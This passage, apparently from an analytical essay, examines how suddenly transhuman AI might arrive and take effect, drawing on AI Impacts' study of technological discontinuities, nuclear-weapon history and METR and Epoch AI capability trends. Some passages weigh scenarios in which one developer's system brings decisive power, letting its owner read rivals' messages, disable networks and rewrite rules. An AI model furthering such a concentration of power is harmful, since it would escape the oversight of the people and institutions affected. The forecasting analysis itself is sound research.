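Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds a model of this. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, imagines an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Each test takes the same time however clever the agent is. Intelligence affects only which hypothesis it tests next. With probability β the agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, then

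chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × r

average wait for a success = time per test ÷ chance that a test succeeds

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. Suppose a test takes 100 days.

| Share of hypotheses that lead to progress | Ordinary agent's wait | Superintelligent agent's wait | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 182 days | 105 days | 1.7 times |
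| 1 in 100 | 917 days | 111 days | 8.3 times |

Intelligence helps most when a few good ideas are hidden among many bad ones, because the ordinary agent then wastes much more time. The superintelligent agent is no faster in this harder case. It must still wait at least the 100 days that one test takes, and its advantage can't exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

Luuk also simulated a search through 100 possible discoveries, some of which depended on others. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each test took one. It ran about nine tests either way, so nearly all the difference came from how long each test took.

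Luuk argues that in the physical world, intelligence tends to have its greatest advantage where tests are slowest. Chemists could in principle make about 10^33 drug-like molecules, which leaves enormous scope for choosing well. But making a candidate takes days or weeks, checking whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Luuk concludes that an intelligence explosion would therefore change the physical world slowly.

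However, the slow tests are an assumption of the model, and the simulation doesn't show how common they are. Luuk's digital scenario has just as many useless hypotheses but fast tests, and he accepts that progress there could be rapid. The ninefold limit also depends on the score he gives the ordinary agent. If that score were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit would be 90-fold.

The model also leaves out some of the ways a clever researcher saves time. Its agent can't run a thousand tests at once, design one experiment that settles several questions, or find a quicker test. A rich developer with a transhuman system would presumably do all three. This would shorten the wait, but some of it would remain where each experiment depends on the previous result.

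### Which effects need adoption?

Whether a discovery has to wait depends on what it is and who must act on it.

| Result | What has to happen next | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Someone, or a computer, checks it | Almost nobody |
| A broken cipher | The owner intercepts messages and reads them | The owner |
| A better AI | The developer trains and runs it | The developer, with enough chips |
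| A weapon design | Engineers build and test the weapon | One government or group |
| A new medicine | Trials, approval, manufacture, prescription | Regulators, factories, doctors, patients |
| A cheaper way to build houses | New equipment, training and building codes | Builders, officials, buyers |
| Automation of most jobs | Employers reorganise their work | Employers throughout the economy |

Automating most jobs is the only effect that clearly requires the AI itself to be widely used. With a new medicine or a cheaper house, only the product has to spread, so in those cases the diffusion view is more an objection to the speed of the change than to the single-system claim.

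The same discovery can also be used for harm faster than for protection. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI has found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. An attacker can exploit such a flaw on the day it is discovered, but the repair protects only computers whose owners install it.

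Much then depends on what counts as a profound effect. A proof could astonish every mathematician and leave most people's lives unchanged. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that from 1945 they put civilisation at risk while ordinary life went on. A few bombs changed little about how most people lived and worked, but they greatly changed which countries could destroy which others, and nobody had to sell them to the public. Building them did take three years and more than 100,000 workers, so a great deal of work can remain after a weapon has been designed.

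The diffusion view is probably right that a transhuman system would take years, and perhaps decades, to have profound effects, if "profound" means a large change in most people's health, income or work. The view is much weaker if "profound" also covers a change in who holds power. A single capable owner could read a rival's secret messages, disable its networks or build a far better AI with very little consent from anyone else. An owner who gained enough power that way might no longer have to wait for regulators, because it could change the rules they enforce.

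## How often have technologies jumped ahead of their trend?

The breakthrough claim is that a single advance would carry AI far beyond its earlier trend. If many technologies have jumped ahead this way, forecasters should find the claim fairly plausible even before looking at AI, but if almost none have, the claim needs strong evidence of its own.

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for cases where a technology had jumped ahead of its trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the playing strength of chess programs.

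AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for images of abrupt-looking graphs. They skipped measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a related measure with usable historical data.

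At each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, whichever seemed to fit. One surprising record didn't change the rate of progress they expected afterwards, but two in a row usually did. They called a jump "large" if it equalled at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if a researcher judged it to be a clear break from an established trend.

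*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that ten events produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events landed at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the trend was too unclear for this to be very surprising. Some events broke several records at once, so AI Impacts counts 88 jumps of more than ten years in total, 39 of them of more than a hundred. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 (32%) had a robust jump of more than a hundred.

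That was more than AI Impacts had expected. When it had confirmed only about five cases, it described the base rate of large jumps as "extremely low". Grace now thinks large jumps are more common than that, though still not very common.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
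| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
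| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### What caused the largest jumps

Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship, which took more than a week. People already used the telegraph on land, and the first transatlantic cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. This was much faster for short messages, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and it took eight years to get another one working, mostly because the project had lost its supporters.

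The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when planes could first fly that far. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Planes got faster every year after that, but the transatlantic record didn't move, because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. When one did in 1919, the record rose to about four times that of the fastest liner, reflecting sixteen years of gradual improvement in speed. The intercontinental missile is a similar case, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of planes or rockets separately could have predicted these jumps.

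AI could jump this way without a breakthrough. If a system has to be reliable enough to finish a whole research project before it's useful without supervision, years of small gains in reliability might have little visible effect until the system passes that threshold.

High-temperature superconductors are closer to the kind of breakthrough in question. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when cold enough. By the 1980s physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). Then two researchers gave up on metal alloys and tried ceramics containing copper and oxygen. Their first success, in 1986, only modestly beat the old record, but within a year a related material had passed 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

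Progress usually seems to be faster after a jump. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it is correct, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect rapid progress for some time afterwards.

### The bomb, with numbers

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the power of explosives with that of an equal weight of TNT. Its record starts in roughly the year 800 with gunpowder, which was about half as powerful as TNT. By 1942 the best explosive was 1.85 times as powerful as TNT. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful.

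growth from 800 to 1942 = 1.85 ÷ 0.5 = 3.7 times in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 605 years

gain in 1945 = 4,500 ÷ 1.85 = about 2,430 times, or 11.25 doublings

size of the jump = 11.25 × 605 − 3 (the years since 1942) = about 6,800 years

AI Impacts rounds this to seven thousand. Its other ways of extending the old trend still gave more than three thousand years. Progress was also faster after the jump than before it. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best weapon of 1960 was five million times as powerful as TNT, so power per kilogram had doubled about every year and a half since 1945.

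Cost didn't jump in the same way. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of actual TNT cost about $10,400. Including the whole wartime project raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. These numbers are rough, and they leave out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost of killing people in cities. It finds that by this measure the first bombs cost about as much as firebombing, even including the cost of the project, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

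AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference. People search hard for improvements in the things they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones, so progress there tends to be smooth. Armies cared about explosive power per kilogram, but they cared more about cost-effectiveness.

### A few devices and no market

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for the whole argument, because they shifted power between countries without ever going on sale. By mid-1946 the United States had built nine bombs and exploded five of them, two over Japanese cities. Japan announced its surrender within a week of the second attack, although historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to that decision.

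The bomb also came as a surprise, since most physicists had not thought such a weapon possible a few years earlier. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the Americans tried to build one almost as soon as it looked feasible, and infers that a bomb was already worth paying for by the time anyone thought of it. The discoverers of a new AI method would be in a similar position if the chips to run it were already plentiful.

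But the breakthrough in physics was public, and it was not enough on its own to produce a bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939, more than six years before the first bomb, and physicists in every major country could read it. Turning the discovery into a weapon took a state project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, about 90% of which went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. The bomb is therefore good evidence that a few devices can have huge effects, but much weaker evidence that one small team with a new idea can build such devices.

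Yudkowsky has compared rapid progress in AI to a nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material to it. Grace points out that this is a different kind of jump from the one in weapon power. Explosives became thousands of times more powerful because splitting atoms releases far more energy than burning chemicals does. So the seven-thousand-year jump isn't evidence that a self-reinforcing process, such as AI improving AI, would produce a sudden rise in capability.

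### Four years of monopoly

In 1998, in another reply to Vinge, the futurist Anders Sandberg used the bomb as evidence against "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Such a technology would have to be almost impossible to counter, even by hiding or infiltration. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to stop rivals from developing anything similar, able to detect their attempts, and willing to use the technology even if desperate opponents might strike back.

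The United States did not meet these conditions. It had only four bombs left in mid-1946, and it could not see clearly what Soviet scientists were doing. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed building up the arsenal and using it to threaten other countries. The United States never did so, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Sandberg expected the same pattern with superintelligence, because competing groups and early prototypes would exist before anyone succeeded.

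He added another reason in a January 1999 exchange with Yudkowsky about nanotechnology. A second group would soon repeat the first group's breakthrough, helped by hints about the method and by knowing that it could be done. Yudkowsky replied that the discoverers might naively publish their work, and someone else would then try to monopolise the technology.

After August 1945, everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which helped America's rivals. A developer that kept its AI secret would give its rivals much less help. It could also copy its AI far faster than the United States could make bombs, which took scarce nuclear material. Shulman (2011) compares the nuclear monopoly with an intelligence explosion and argues that much depends on how quickly the leader improves by its own efforts relative to how quickly its technology spreads to others. The four-year nuclear monopoly was too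 short for the United States to gain lasting control, but a developer whose system improved quickly enough might need much less time.

The end of the American monopoly didn't end the bomb's effects on world politics, and in some ways the second owner made them larger.

### What is the base rate?

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but it had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies. However, some trends covered only a short period and may have had jumps that the researchers didn't see.

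Two other figures seem to conflict. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year. If transhuman AI were ten years away, this would suggest roughly a 1% chance of one before then. But large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. By that measure, a technology has about a one-in-seven chance of first reaching any given level in a large jump.

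The figures differ because the yearly rate includes long periods in which very little happened. The 14% is more relevant to the breakthrough claim, which is about how AI will reach a particular level, not whether a jump will happen next year. But it is an average over trends chosen for their jumps, so the figure for technologies in general is probably lower.

Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He read about 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged whether progress in each had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies, and guessed that about a third of those 12 would count as large and robust if someone measured them properly. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or roughly 10%.

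Such quick judgements probably overcount jumps. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study noticed that it included eight of Sempere's technologies. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, but the study's measurements had confirmed only three. If the same proportion held for all 12 of his big jumps, about five would be confirmed, which is close to his own estimate of four, though eight cases are too few to settle much.

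Some of the largest jumps are based on very sparse records. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years, while two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years each. AI Impacts suspects that the researchers don't know about the machines that preceded those two gins.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve is used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that British warships had actually been following, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Forecasters face the same choice with AI, where a leap above a steady exponential may be close to what an accelerating trend would have predicted.

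### Jumps in a measure and jumps in history

Several of the ten events had little effect on most people. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload, and was meant mainly to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. High-temperature superconductors won their discoverers a Nobel Prize but have changed daily life very little.

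But some famous inventions barely show up as jumps. Penicillin produced no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, partly because the previous treatment also worked, though it was much more unpleasant. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's cotton gin. The printing press more clearly sped up the growth of book production, which had been doubling every 104 years and then began to double every 43.

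A jump in capability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large social effect. Use can change abruptly even when a technology improves gradually. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (October 2026) describes a 1999 model by Loch and Huberman in which this happens. In the model, people resist switching to a new technology, and its value to each user depends on how many others have it, so small technical improvements can lead to a sudden switch.

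Another commenter on Sempere's post doubts that smoothness on a graph matters much. Shipbuilding may have improved steadily in Europe, but that made no difference to the Aztecs, who saw only the result. Similarly, the developer of an unreleased AI might see its test scores rise smoothly from week to week, while everyone else learned about the last two years of progress in a day.

### Is AI like other technologies?

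*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, starts from Grace's survey and argues that large jumps are especially rare where people are already working hard to improve something. Research in such a field splits into many lines of work. If ten contribute equally and one suddenly doubles its contribution, the total rises by only a tenth.

The survey gives this some support. Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are rarely the main thing people want. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Three trends meant to measure overall value for money had none, though good data for such measures are hard to find. General ability at intellectual work is close to the main thing AI developers want, so on this evidence it should be less prone to jumps than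 the average trend in the survey.

But the argument works only if one line of work can make up for another. In early aviation, more speed could not make up for a lack of range. The Google DeepMind paper also limits its prediction to jumps relative to inputs, such as computing power and research effort. If those inputs grew very quickly, AI could still improve a great deal in a short time.

People disagree about the right comparison partly because they disagree about history. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AGI to transform society often differ from sceptics more in their view of technological change than in their technical knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, believes that individual technologies level off but newer ones replace them, so that overall progress follows a smooth exponential. A 2005 study of 14 technologies by Sood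 and Tellis, summarised in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found that individual technologies instead improved in steps, separated by periods of little improvement. A forecaster can therefore expect either smooth or sudden progress, depending on whether AI seems more like one technology or a series of them.

Sempere started from about 10% and raised his estimate of the chance of a large robust jump in AI to perhaps 30%, though he admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment. He put the rate at about 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps.

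The survey's definition of "large" also makes such jumps almost impossible in a fast-moving field. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a century of progress is a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. One of Sempere's commenters imagined a secret American AI project that had spent $1 trillion by 2020, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. AI developers' use of computing power was then growing so quickly that a project 10,000 times larger would have been just under four years ahead. Even the 2,430-fold leap from chemical explosives to Fat Man would be only about 11 years of progress in a field that doubled every year.

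## Has AI progress been smooth or sudden so far?

The best language models have improved very quickly since 2019, but mostly at a steady pace. On the main measures of general ability, the largest single steps have equaled months of earlier progress, not years. The pace has increased at least once, though, and probably twice.

### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It rates an AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. An AI with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI usually finishes much sooner.

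METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

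An AI has a one-in-two chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an AI with a two-hour horizon has a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days since 2024. These figures depend on the choice of tasks, as METR's earlier set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023.

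The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Few of the tasks are long enough to challenge such a model. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

The next model looked like a leap. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports, METR put it at about 12 hours. We can size the jump by comparing it with the 131-day trend:

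gain from 5.3 to 12 hours = 1.17 doublings

gain expected in 76 days = 76 ÷ 131 = 0.58 doublings

size of the jump = (1.17 − 0.58) × 131 = about 77 days

Opus 4.6 was two and a half months ahead of schedule, but its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end it was no better than Opus 4.5, and at the high end it was about 13 months ahead. A ten-year jump was never realistic in a field that moves this fast.

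By May 2026 the test's tasks were too short to measure the best models well, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a new version that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would have become 40 hours by about August. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but nothing here suggests a break in the trend.

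Forecasters have sometimes expected a jump that did not come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably good arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, because developers were spending far more on training. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

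### Is the time horizon a good ruler?

Several people have reanalysed METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Results on a separate set of machine-learning problems are similar. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a single curve fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026 well, although language models estimated how long the problems would take people.

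A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

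GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about six minutes, and by February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour. The best models crossed the easy stretch in those nine months, so part of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from the tasks.

### A ruler made from many tests

The research organisation Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to get around a common problem. A test that is hard enough for today's models would have given every model of 2020 a score of zero, and a test from 2020 gives every current model nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index, which links tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known scores:

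score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all equally hard, scores rise from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a small range of capability.

Ho and colleagues applied this to 179 models and 38 tests. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the same scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

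The largest step between record-holders in their list of notable models came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its o1 models. Developers had trained these to reason, which means working through a problem at length before answering. The best earlier model on the list was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 1.81. One of the new models, o1-mini, reached 2.16. The trend would have given 0.13 units over those 12 weeks:

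size of the jump = (0.35 − 0.13) ÷ 0.55 = 0.4 years, or about five months

Reasoning training is probably the most important new method of recent years, and its introduction raised this index by as much as five months of ordinary progress would. Its larger effect may have been to keep progress fast afterwards.

The index also has limitations. It reduces ability to one number, although some companies' models are better at code and others at images. It probably overrates the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models have yet done well.

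### Has the slope changed?

Epoch AI estimates that its index rose about 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. That is five months before the first o1 model, but there are too few record-setting models to date the change precisely. METR's data show a similar speed-up from about the same time. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both depend heavily on tests with answers that a program can check, and developers have learned to train for that kind of task.

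The evidence for a second change comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a different baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, and an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up.

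If the speed of progress doubles and stays doubled, the gains gradually add up to the equivalent of a jump. After one year at double speed, a developer is one year ahead of its old trend. With the interval Mowshowitz gives, Anthropic would be between about four months and two years ahead.

### A chain of breakthroughs?

AI's smooth curve may itself consist of breakthroughs, as Kurzweil's view of technology would suggest. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's trend combines two technologies. One is the base model, which improved as developers used more data and larger models. The other is reasoning training. Each follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. They multiply, because reasoning is worth little without a good base model:

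time horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without that training.

Suppose three technologies arrive in turn, and each raises ability tenfold over two years before levelling off. Ability is 10 times its starting value after two years, 100 times after four and 1,000 times after six. Those points fit an exponential curve perfectly, and anyone who plots them may well extend it. But if no fourth technology arrives, ability stops growing after year six.

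Ge and colleagues fitted their model to the 15 record-setting AI models in METR's data up to November 2025. In the fit, the S-curve for base models starts to flatten after its midpoint in November 2024, and the S-curve for reasoning after its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off.

They compared several curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the curve and the measured horizons:

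| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, each an S-curve | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, each an exponential | 2,875 |

We can't tell from these figures which shape is right. The model with two S-curves has more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they used to fit it. The model with two exponentials, in the last row, can reproduce METR's single exponential if reasoning gets almost no weight, yet its error is eight times as large. So the differences must come partly from the fitting methods, which didn't all minimise the same quantity. Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this and present their S-curve model as a plausible alternative to METR's, not a refutation of it.

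Their simplest curve, a single S-curve, has already failed. Its midpoint was in June 2025, when the best horizon was roughly 100 minutes. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so this one would never have gone much above 200 minutes, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours eight months after the midpoint. METR had warned that this could happen, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and tiny changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously. Early data also count against the model with two S-curves. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of levelling off, though only a few months have passed since the two forecasts diverged.

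The idea of a chain is harder to test than either curve because, if progress continues, its defenders can say that another breakthrough must have arrived. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether to expect another one.

If they are right about the past, progress would stop without new ideas. But a typical breakthrough would only keep AI on its trend, as reasoning training apparently did, and reaching transhuman AI in a single step would require a breakthrough far larger than any so far.

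### How steady improvement can look sudden

Long tasks can turn a small improvement into a large one. Suppose a task has 500 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it:

chance of finishing = (chance of getting each step right)^500

An AI that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable finishes it 61% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the system had gone from useless to useful for a customer who needed the whole task done.

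The same thing happens if the error rate falls steadily, for example by half with each new model:

| Errors per step | Success on one step | Success on the 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 99.5% | 8% |
| 1 in 400 | 99.75% | 29% |
| 1 in 800 | 99.875% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,600 | 99.9375% | 73% |

This also helps to explain METR's exponential trend. An AI that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. Each time the error rate halves, the time horizon roughly doubles. Similarly, work by Sinha and others, cited by Ge and colleagues, finds that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete.

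A mistake is less likely to ruin a real task, because an AI can notice it and go back to fix it. A model that learns to catch most of its own mistakes could therefore improve very suddenly on long tasks, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers had a version of this dispute a few years ago. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when the score rose sharply. If abilities could appear without warning, a slightly larger model might be able to do something dangerous that smaller ones couldn't.

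Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the apparently sudden emergence of abilities in larger models to how tests are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two measures that give no credit for a near miss. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly with size.

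Later work found that scoring was only part of the explanation. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

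Some thresholds are therefore real, but forecasters can predict at least some of them. Partial credit is better for forecasting because it shows progress before the threshold, but it is often the wrong measure of consequences. A program that is 95% correct may not run at all, and an attacker who gets most of a password right still can't log in.

### Two recent surprises

In spring 2025, professional forecasters were far better than AI at predicting real events. They led the best bots by 20 points per question in contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

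The gap was already similarly small in spring 2026, so nearly all of the change happened within a year. Two readings a year apart can't show whether the gap shrank by five points every three months or one new model closed most of it in a week. The tie isn't a special point in the bots' progress either, since any steady improvement that starts below human level and continues has to pass it. It may also be hard for the bots to outperform humans, because some events are close to unpredictable for anyone.

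Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported a best score of 8% in January 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The starting score was low by design, because the exam's makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. The later score also comes from a model with tools, while the 8% came from one without them. Tools alone can make a large difference. In February 2025, weeks after the exam came out, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 26.6% by combining a newer model with web browsing.

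If ability had increased at a constant rate over the 22 months, a curve of the kind behind Epoch's index implies that the score would have risen from 8% to 17% after a quarter of the time, 33% after half, 55% after three quarters and 74% at the end. The score would have risen more than three times as fast near the middle as at the beginning, even though ability grew at a constant rate. Deep Research was about eight months ahead of this path. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 37.5% without tools in November 2025, was only slightly ahead of it. Progress on the exam therefore seems to have been fast and fairly smooth, with a jump when developers added tools.

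### Tests of judgement

Most of these measures use questions with definite answers. Transhuman-level AI would also have to choose which questions to ask, and AI's record at that is much shorter and less impressive. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

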